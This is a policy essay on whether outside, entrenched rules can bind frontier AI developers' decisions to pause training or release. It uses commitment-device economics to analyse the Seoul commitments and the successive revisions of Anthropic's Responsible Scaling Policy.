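# Whether external, hard-to-revise rules can bind AI developers' safety decisions

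## What it means to bind a safety decision in advance

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence repeatedly have to decide whether to train a new model, release it, and keep it running once people depend on it. They make these decisions without knowing how dangerous the model is. Testers can check whether it finds security flaws in software or coaches a novice through a laboratory protocol, but nobody can test what millions of users will do with it. Binding such a decision in advance means choosing, before the model exists, which findings would stop the work, and making that choice hard to undo when the findings arrive. Economists call this a commitment device, which removes or penalises a later choice so that other people believe the promise. The alternative is discretion, the freedom to decide case by case.

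Discretion lets a developer adapt in a field that changes monthly, but a developer that promises in good faith to stop may find reasons to carry on when money is at stake and competitors are close behind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. One remedy is delegation, in which another body with its own mandate makes the decision under rules the developer cannot easily change. Some of the people whose work this would restrain want something like it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks grew faster than human oversight could manage (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026).

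### Who decides now

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. A framework's main component is the capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a required safeguard or decision once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind, for example, once set a threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The required safeguard might be tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Some developers have gone further and made a pause commitment, a promise not to train or release a model until the stated safeguards are in place.

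AI companies apply their safety frameworks to themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and found that executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's framework includes the line "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but leadership can decide without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final determination under the policy that Stelling and colleagues quote. Unusually, Naver, the Korean internet company, reserves the final decision for its board.

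A government has overridden this arrangement at least once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to a restricted sibling, Mythos 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic then switched both off for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that no government action had taken a model away from the general public before. A state can therefore stop a release within hours. But the government did this through export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners rather than to determine whether a model is safe to run.

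### The promise made at Seoul

The best-known attempt to bind these decisions in advance dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Under the text, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds, it undertook "not to develop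 or deploy a model or system at all". It also agreed to publish a framework covering these steps before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

That promise is strong, but two other provisions weaken it a good deal. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they publicly explained why. On a literal reading, a company whose model crossed a threshold could keep the agreement by changing the threshold and explaining the change. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". His comment appears in the government's announcement, which FE News carried as *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

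Four more companies signed later, making twenty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025 it showed twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The other eight signatories had not published one, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that these included all three Chinese signatories. (IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.) xAI had a draft ready for February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the final version, Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). It published the final version later. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the think tank IAPS found in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that several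 signatories still had no framework, and judged that the Seoul promise had had limited practical effect.

Whether the frameworks promise to stop matters more than whether companies published them, and mostly they soften that promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about pauses. They also scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries like nuclear power and aviation, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. I would not rely heavily on those percentages, since the criteria are demanding and a company may behave better than it writes. The wording on pauses is harder to dismiss, because outsiders have nothing else to hold the company to.

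Companies have also revised their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a deployment on the grounds that the model poses little extra risk relative to competitors' models. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. These changes don't prove bad faith, since companies learn and a threshold drafted in 2023 may have been a poor one. But as Stelling and colleagues observe, when a company gives no reasons for a change, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

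At Seoul, the governments of 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Less than two years later, the New Delhi declaration did not mention frontier AI, and the developers' new commitments there covered usage data and multilingual testing, which IAPS calls a retreat from Seoul. More pledges followed in 2026, including a White House accord in September. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting convened by King Charles. Their aim, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

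### Five questions about any rule

People usually sort rules for AI into "voluntary" and "binding", and the Seoul record shows why that is too coarse. The promise was strict in what it forbade and loose in nearly everything around it. How tightly a rule binds depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who can change it, and by what procedure?
3. Who judges whether the developer has complied?
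4. What does a breach cost?
5. Whom does the rule cover?

Here is roughly where the main kinds of rule fall. Details differ between countries, and individual contracts and treaties vary even more.

| | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who judges | Cost of a breach | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | The company, at will | Mostly the company | Reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | The company |
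| Contract | The parties | The parties, by agreement | A court or arbitrator, if someone sues | Usually damages | The parties |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, usually by simple majority | Regulators and courts | Fines, injunctions, sometimes prison | Everyone in the jurisdiction |
| Constitutional rule | A constitutional convention, or a legislature under a special procedure | Supermajorities, often in several bodies | Usually courts | Courts void the offending act | Mainly the state |
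| Treaty | Governments | The member states, though one can often leave alone | Member states, sometimes a tribunal or inspectorate | Diplomatic or trade retaliation | States that join |

A pledge is at the weak end of every column, though breaking one can have consequences. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what its peers do, so a practice that began as a promise can become the standard for everyone. He also thinks companies take the risk to their reputations seriously, provided that governments and the public keep watching. But he says a company can withdraw whenever it likes and suffer little for it. One column can also change without the others. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework. Hiring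 an outside auditor changes who judges compliance only if the auditor can examine substance as well as procedure and publish freely. Anthropic's outside reviewers checked only procedure under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

Contracts bind safety decisions less firmly than they appear to. Suppose a developer promises its cloud supplier that it will stop training at some threshold. The supplier can release the developer from that promise, and would probably earn more by doing so. The people at risk from the model are not parties to the contract and will often have no right to sue.

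Constitutional rules and treaties are hard to rewrite but reach companies only indirectly. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A constitutional clause could stop a later Congress from abolishing a safety authority, but legislators would still have to pass an ordinary law telling developers what to do. Treaties also work mostly through national law, and a treaty that is hard to amend may be much easier to leave. For example, a state can quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

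### Outside the company, and hard to change

A rule is external if someone other than the developer controls it. It is hard to revise if changing it takes more than an ordinary decision, for example a supermajority or a long waiting period. Lawyers call this entrenchment. A rule can have either property without the other, although people often conflate the two when they discuss binding rules.

A safety regulation that a minister can amend by signing a new version is fully external, because the developer cannot change it. Yet the developer needs to persuade only one person, who may be facing an election or a rival country's announcement. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shows how fast the executive can act, at least when imposing restrictions. Paying subscribers had access to Fable 5 again by early July.

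A company charter might require four fifths of shareholder votes to remove a safety clause. This offers some protection, because executives cannot drop the clause on their own in a bad quarter. But the shareholders who vote still own the company and stand to lose money from a pause, and founders who hold enough of the votes can remove the clause themselves. A regulator has no role unless a separate law provides for one.

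Giving a safety decision to someone outside the developer changes who decides and, with luck, that person's incentives. Making the rule hard to revise slows any change to it, so that a few weeks of panic or excitement cannot undo it. Bad rules also take longer to fix, which is a serious drawback in AI, where Google DeepMind rewrote its own thresholds within a single year.

### The argument in five premises

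The case for handing safety decisions to an outside authority under hard-to-revise rules can now be put in order:

1. Developers revise their safety promises under pressure, including promises they made sincerely.
2. An outside authority would hold to the rule under the same pressure.
3. The authority's rules can be good enough, which means stopping dangerous systems without stopping a great deal else, and staying sensible as the technology changes.
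4. The authority can detect breaches and punish them heavily enough to matter.
5. The rules cover the rivals whose competition creates the pressure.

If all five hold, a promise to stop becomes believable and worth relying on. The Seoul record gives only limited support to the first premise. It shows companies softening their commitments, but the texts alone cannot establish that pressure was the cause. If the companies were mainly correcting mistakes, taking away their discretion would do harm.

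The argument for an external authority requires only that the regulator be harder to sway than the developer's own executives, not that it be incorruptible. This condition could fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the firms it oversees, or because the government that created the regulator wants the models as badly as the company does. The usual defence is legal independence, which protects the regulator from people who would gain by changing its decisions. To detect and punish violations, the regulator also needs power, including the power to issue a stop order, a legally binding instruction to halt training, release or operation.

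Competition makes the premises hard to separate. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. Some frameworks build this problem in by measuring acceptable risk against what competitors have released, so one company's lower standard lowers the bar for the rest. An authority that covered every company would remove much of the reason to cut corners. If it left out the main rivals, it would face the argument executives used to hear, that the model is coming anyway and someone less careful will build it, and it would be less likely to hold firm.

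## Why decision-makers abandon plans they made in good faith

Outsiders cannot tell from the texts alone why companies softened their safety promises. Some companies may never have meant them. But economists have shown that a decision-maker can make a plan sincerely, encounter nothing unexpected, and still have good reason to abandon it. A binding rule can prevent that kind of reversal. Decision-makers also break promises for other reasons that look the same from outside, and in those cases a binding rule may help much less or do harm.

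### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains time inconsistency using the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain. Dams and levees are expensive, so the best outcome is empty land, and the government announces that it will not build any flood protection. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can predict that once families have moved in, paying for levees will be a better choice for the government than letting homes flood. So people build houses on the flood plain, and the government then has army engineers build the levees.

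Nothing in this example takes the government by surprise, and its aims never change. Refusing to build the levees was the best plan only while it could still influence where people settled. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not to blame, since even an official who weighs the whole future will build the levees once the houses are there. He overlooks that people chose where to live by predicting his decision.

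Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided case by case would refuse every patent. Inventors who expected this would invent less. Few people would defend such a policy, and governments instead fix the length of a patent in advance. For the flood plain, the obvious fix is a law against building there, which restrains the householders rather than the government.

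Fischer (1988) recounts that before 1977 the case for rules faced the objection that a policymaker with full discretion could simply adopt any desirable policy. That objection still holds when nobody else acts on a policymaker's promise beforehand. Kydland and Prescott call this a game against nature. An engineer who has only a river to deal with, for example, loses nothing by deciding late. A developer's safety promise is partly a game against nature, since a model's ability to find security flaws does not depend on what anyone expects of the company. Time inconsistency arises only because people also rely on the promise, such as legislators who hold off on a law or researchers who take a job because of it.

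### The inflation example, step by step

The standard example comes from central banking. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on how fast they expect prices to rise. If prices rise faster than expected, wages are low relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and produce more. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it. A policymaker can therefore create a temporary boom by causing more inflation than people expected.

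Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, a working paper that became a well-known 1983 article, turned this into a small model. The version below uses output where they used unemployment, and its numbers are only illustrative. Write π for inflation in per cent and y for output relative to its normal level:

y = π − expected π

Loss = π² + 0.5(y − 2)²

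The policymaker wants the loss to be as small as possible. The first term is the loss from inflation, which quadruples when inflation doubles. The second term reflects the policymaker's desire for output two points above normal. Barro and Gordon justify a target like this by noting that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the level that is best for the public.

Suppose the policymaker promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the policymaker keeps the promise. Output stays at its normal level of 0, two points short of the target, and the loss is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

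If people believe the promise, the policymaker can reduce the loss by breaking it, because a little inflation does little harm and raises output. The best choice is inflation of 0.67, which raises output to 0.67 as well. Inflation then adds 0.44 to the loss and the remaining shortfall in output adds 0.89, so the total falls to 1.33.

But people can make the same calculation. If they expect inflation of 0.67, the policymaker's best choice rises to 0.89, and if they expect 0.89, it rises to 0.96. Expected and actual inflation settle at 1, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit. Inflation no longer surprises anyone, so output returns to 0 and the loss is 1 + 2 = 3.

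| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Promise believed and broken | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Everyone expects a breach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Promise kept, but nobody believes it | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4.5 |

The policymaker makes the best available choice every time and ends up with a loss of 3 when 2 was possible. In the last row, people expect inflation of 1 and the policymaker delivers zero, so wages are too high, output falls and the loss is 4.5. Even a policymaker who wants to keep the promise therefore does better by breaking it. Barro and Gordon compare advising such a policymaker to keep prices stable with advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

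The bad outcome in this model arises even though the policymaker wants what the public wants. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, describes this as the surprising part of Kydland and Prescott's result, which holds even in a society of identical households. The bad outcome occurs only because the policymaker wants more output than normal. If the target were 0 instead of 2, zero inflation would always be the best choice and nobody would need a rule. Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, similarly changes what the decision-maker wants.

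### A pledge that pays to break

A developer's pause commitment can have the same structure. The figures in this example are invented. A company promises not to release any model above a certain capability threshold until specified safeguards are in place, and everyone expects one of its models to cross the threshold within two years. The promise earns trust at once. Cautious customers sign contracts, safety-minded researchers join, and legislators move on to other issues. Suppose all this is worth $9bn to the company.

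Two years later, the model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are not ready. Releasing it anyway is worth $10bn. The company expects to bear $2bn of the resulting harm itself, for example through lawsuits, while the rest falls on other people. Breaking the promise also costs it $1bn in lost trust. This is much less than the $9bn that trust brought in, because the customers have already signed and the legislators have already moved on. The company's gain from breaking its promise is therefore:

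$10bn − $2bn − $1bn = $7bn

It will keep the promise only if something outside the company adds a cost of more than $7bn.

The outcomes fall in the same order as in the inflation example. If people trust a company's promise, the company makes $9bn + $7bn = $16bn by breaking it and $9bn by keeping it. If nobody believes the promise, the company has no trust to gain or lose, and it releases the model for $10bn − $2bn = $8bn. The first company to make such a promise might make the $16bn, but once people understand the incentives, only the $9bn and $8bn outcomes remain possible. The company would therefore be better off if breaking the promise carried a penalty large enough to make people believe it.

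That conclusion depends on how much trust is worth to the company. If trust brought in $5bn instead of $9bn, the company would rather remain unbound, even if that meant not being trusted. The public might still want to bind the company against its will, since the company bears only $2bn of the harm. Liability could replace a penalty, because a company that expected to bear more than $9bn of the harm itself would keep its promise without a fine.

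A penalty also has to allow for breaches that nobody discovers. If the chance of detection is one in two, a fine of $7bn costs the company only $3.5bn on average, so the fine has to exceed $14bn to deter a breach. At one in four it has to exceed $28bn, and at one in ten $70bn. These figures assume that the company loses the $1bn of trust whether or not the authorities detect the breach. If customers learn of it only when the authorities do, the fines have to exceed $15bn, $31bn and $79bn. A promise not to train a model is much harder to check than a promise not to release one, because a release is public and training takes place inside data centres that outsiders rarely enter.

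### Binding yourself and binding other people

Giving up a choice can strengthen someone's bargaining position. The economist Thomas Schelling had this idea in graduate school, and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he quotes his own formulation of it: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it confirmed. A buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price may get a better deal than one who can, provided the seller knows about the limit. Similarly, if a chief executive is legally unable to release a model and tells investors so, they have little reason to press for its release. An executive who has only promised not to release it may face the same argument from investors every quarter.

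People also restrict their own future choices because they distrust their later selves. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, opens with Homer's story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the ship. The political theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard image of precommitment. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, sorts the methods people use. They remove an option, penalize it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. A stop order removes an option, a fine penalizes it, and a compulsory waiting period before release delays it.

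The image of Ulysses tied to the mast fits politics less well, and Elster came to think he had relied on it too much. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza, who likened Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Elster had earlier treated independent central banks and regular elections as ways for a society to bind itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also constrained others by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

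One of Elster's examples in *Ulises revisitado* comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the new assembly was meeting. The constitution of 1791 then barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. Elster observes that the king had no part in that decision, so it was hardly self-restraint. Majorities similarly bind their successors. If 51% of a constitutional assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority, they can require a 67% vote to change the property clause. Elster does find real cases of self-binding, such as Hungary's assembly of 1989–90, which created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

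He also points out that a person who inherits a fortune can lock it in a bank deposit for a year, because the bank is outside his control. A whole society has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, except perhaps international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. This matters for AI because a state can hold companies to their commitments, but is in a much weaker position when it wants to restrain itself.

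Seip's remark is also a reason to examine a developer's motives when it supports regulation. The company may want help keeping its own promise, or it may want a rule that burdens newcomers more than it burdens the company. The rule might be good in either case, just as a ban on building protects a flood plain whatever its sponsors' motives. But the company's support is poor evidence that it expects the rule to restrain its own behaviour.

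### Four causes that look alike

When a developer drops or weakens a safety promise, at least four different things may have happened.

The first reason is time inconsistency, which arises when a company's promise has already won other people's trust, keeping it has become expensive, and the company foresaw this or could have. A binding rule solves this problem because the company can't win trust with a promise and then break it to take the $7bn. If the trust is worth enough, the company itself gains from being bound.

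Sometimes a company abandons a plan because its preferences have changed. A new chief executive may care less about safety than the last one, or an investor with different priorities may have gained control. The same people may also get carried away before a launch, and *Ulysses Revisited* lists passion as a separate reason for self-restraint. Binding holds the company to its earlier wishes. This can be hard to justify for a private resolution, since it is not obvious why a person's past self should overrule a considered change of mind. But other people relied on the company's safety pledge and would bear much of the risk. Their claim still holds after the company changes leaders, so binding is a reasonable remedy here too.

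Binding decision-makers to a plan does harm when their reason for abandoning it is new information. Suppose a company sets a threshold in 2024, and testers find in 2026 that models above it are harmless, or that a cheap safeguard works just as well as the one it promised. A company free to revise its promise would rightly carry on, while a bound company would have to stop for no safety benefit. Careful drafting can reduce this harm. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, contrasts a flat ban on flood relief with rules that set out in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. A pause rule could likewise end the pause once the model passes a named test, but this covers only the discoveries that the drafters thought of. The harm arises mainly when new information justifies less caution, because a company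 that learns its model is more dangerous than expected can usually go beyond what the rule requires.

Finally, a decision-maker may abandon a plan because a rival has acted. In the invented example, suppose a competitor has just released an equally capable model. Customers will now leave if the company waits, so releasing its own model is worth $12bn instead of $10bn. Much of the harm will happen whatever the company does, so its own release adds only $0.5bn to the losses it expects to bear. The penalty needed to keep it to its promise rises to $12bn − $0.5bn − $1bn = $10.5bn. The pause also protects the public less than before, so the larger penalty achieves less safety. Binding removes this cause only if it also covers the competitor, in which case none of these figures would have changed. Formal models of races between developers start from the same problem.

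A company's explanation does little to show which of the four reasons led it to change a promise. New information is the most respectable reason, so a company moved by any of the other three has a strong incentive to cite it. Timing is better evidence. If the company already knew the supposedly new fact when it made the promise, new information cannot be the cause. The direction of the changes is also evidence, since a company that is honestly learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose. A run of relaxations just before the thresholds take effect would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a company that deliberately set cautious thresholds at first would mostly relax them as it learned. Google DeepMind's provision about the risk of its models relative to competitors' points openly to competition as the reason. xAI could have had any of the four reasons for replacing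 "would" with "may".

### When reputation is enough

The main alternative to a binding rule is the prospect of having to deal with the same people again. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) works out when this prospect is enough to make a policymaker keep his promises. In the model, people trust the policymaker until he breaks a promise, then expect the worst for one period before trusting him again. He compares what he would gain today by breaking a promise (the "temptation") with what he would lose tomorrow (the "enforcement").

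In the earlier example, breaking the promise lowers today's loss from 2 to 1.33, a gain of 0.67. But people then expect inflation tomorrow, which raises tomorrow's loss from 2 to 3. The policymaker therefore keeps the promise if he cares about tomorrow at least two thirds as much as today. If people never trusted him again, he would keep it if he cared at least 40% as much about each period as about the one before. The result depends heavily on how long people distrust him, because a reputation he could restore instantly would not restrain him at all. Barro and Gordon say they have no satisfactory way to determine how long the distrust lasts.

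In Barro and Gordon's own version of the model, each point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit. If the public punishes a broken promise for only one period, reputation can never sustain a promise of zero inflation, but it can sustain a weaker one. A policymaker who cares half as much about the next period as about the current one can credibly promise a third of the inflation that people would otherwise expect, and one who cares 90% as much can promise about a twentieth. This suggests a fairly innocent explanation for why companies write "may consider" in their safety frameworks. A company that knows it would break a strict promise under pressure may write down only what it expects to keep.

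Barro and Gordon's 1981 paper identified three situations in which concern for reputation fails to make people keep their promises, and all three look likely for a pause commitment. The first is a known final round. Nobody has a reputation to protect in that round, so everyone expects a breach, which removes the reason to keep the promise in the round before, and so on back to the start. Developers do not face a fixed last round, but executives who believe that the next model will determine who dominates the industry may act as though they do. The second is an unusually large one-off gain from breaking the promise. A promise to pause comes due just when the company has a much more capable model to sell. The third is a breach that outsiders cannot verify. A central bank can blame inflation on events beyond its control, and a developer can claim, based on its own tests, that its model fell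 just short of the threshold.

In the inflation model, the public suffers from inflation and also punishes the central bank by expecting more of it. The Cleveland Fed's *Time-Consistent Rules in Monetary and Fiscal Policy* describes how quickly this can happen: when a government interferes with its central bank, lenders demand higher interest rates, and the bank may need years to win back their confidence. An AI developer that breaks a pause commitment faces less of this pressure, because its customers get a better product and many of the people it puts at risk buy nothing from it that they could stop buying. Employees can resign and legislators can act, but in the invented example their displeasure costs the company only $1bn. Without an outside penalty, the company would keep its promise only if lost trust cost it more than $8bn. At $1bn a year, the public would have to stay angry for more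 than eight years, even if the company gave later losses as much weight as earlier ones.

Reputation works better for smaller promises that come due often and outsiders can check. A company that promises to publish safety test results with every new model has to keep that promise several times a year, gains little by skipping one report, and cannot hide the omission.

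## Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment, and pauses made without one

Anthropic has published every version of its safety policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, explained at length why he wanted to remove the old pause commitment. Outsiders can therefore check his explanation against the policies' wording and dates, which is rarely possible when a company changes a promise. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it chose to stop work on its most capable models more than once in 2026.

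### From "commit to pause" to "strongly consider pausing"

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of that time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting and copying themselves without human help. Each level had its own security measures and limits on release. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became too capable for the measures it had in place.

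Anthropic also planned how to keep the promise. It would test a model whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests would trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that training would stop before a model became dangerous. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

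Anthropic allowed almost no exceptions to its commitments because of competitors' behaviour. In a footnote, it refused to treat a dangerous model as acceptable merely because other companies had dangerous models too, since that would start a "race to the bottom". It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where Anthropic's own AI could help with the defence. Even then, the company would consult governments before loosening its rules and publish its reasons as far as it could.

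Thirteen months later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this exception with a much wider one. The new clause applied if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, because its models would add only a little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe, so an ordinary competitor could be enough. It also allowed the comparison with other companies' models that Anthropic had ruled out in 2023.

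This clause, too, was in a footnote, so anyone who read only the main text would have thought the promise much firmer than it was. The main text remained strict. It said that Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 protection and the company could not secure it, even with temporary measures. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

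Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever others do, mainly keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

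| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop or delay | Its safeguards fall behind its models | The same, unless temporary measures give equal protection | It has a clear lead, or all close competitors are demonstrably safe and it lags behind them |
| When rivals excuse it | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | A rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | It needs no excuse outside the two cases above |
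| What it owes the public if it goes ahead | Consultation with governments and a public case | An admission of the overall risk, and lobbying for regulation | A published risk assessment, which covers competitors if the decision relies on them |

The most important change applies when nobody knows what competitors are doing. The 2024 footnote required Anthropic to have evidence about a rival before weakening its safeguards, whereas version 3.0 requires it to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information about them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes the same reversal. The company used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if others did not match them, but now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same.

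Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) described version 3.1, from April, as clarifying that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. By version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require it. Any company is free to pause without such a policy. Version 3.2, however, added a real check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that Anthropic consults on policy changes, can now demand an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

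### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument depends on two assumptions that are hard to test: that having Anthropic at the frontier makes other developers' AI safer, and that a company that pauses cannot catch up. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

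Keeping the promise was about to become much harder. Holden Karnofsky gave his own reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the same day. He reports that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the next thresholds, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to achieve such security in that time except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

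Karnofsky's second argument is that the old rule put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to say that the company's safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but his account is still valuable evidence because he worked on the policy full-time and had little to gain by admitting the pressure.

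The argument Karnofsky stresses most is about the "grey zone", his term for when a developer can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its models carried little risk of helping people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to Anthropic's announcement, part of the difficulty is that its models pass most of the quick tests, which proves little, while laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

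The original plan assumed that a model would visibly cross a line and that governments would then act. Karnofsky now thinks that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the risk seriously, and could have prompted action on the industry's collective problem. They don't expect the same effect from a report in which the company admits unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no developer has paused in the grey zone.

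Karnofsky also makes a more general case against rigid commitments, though he thinks they work when the goal is ambitious but achievable. The old policy required Anthropic to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. The next set of goals was so far out of reach that it produced no comparable urgency. People could only gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope for a later deadline. He argues that when staff find a commitment unreasonable, they satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. Such a commitment also takes safety staff away from more useful work and makes other people hostile to safety rules in general.

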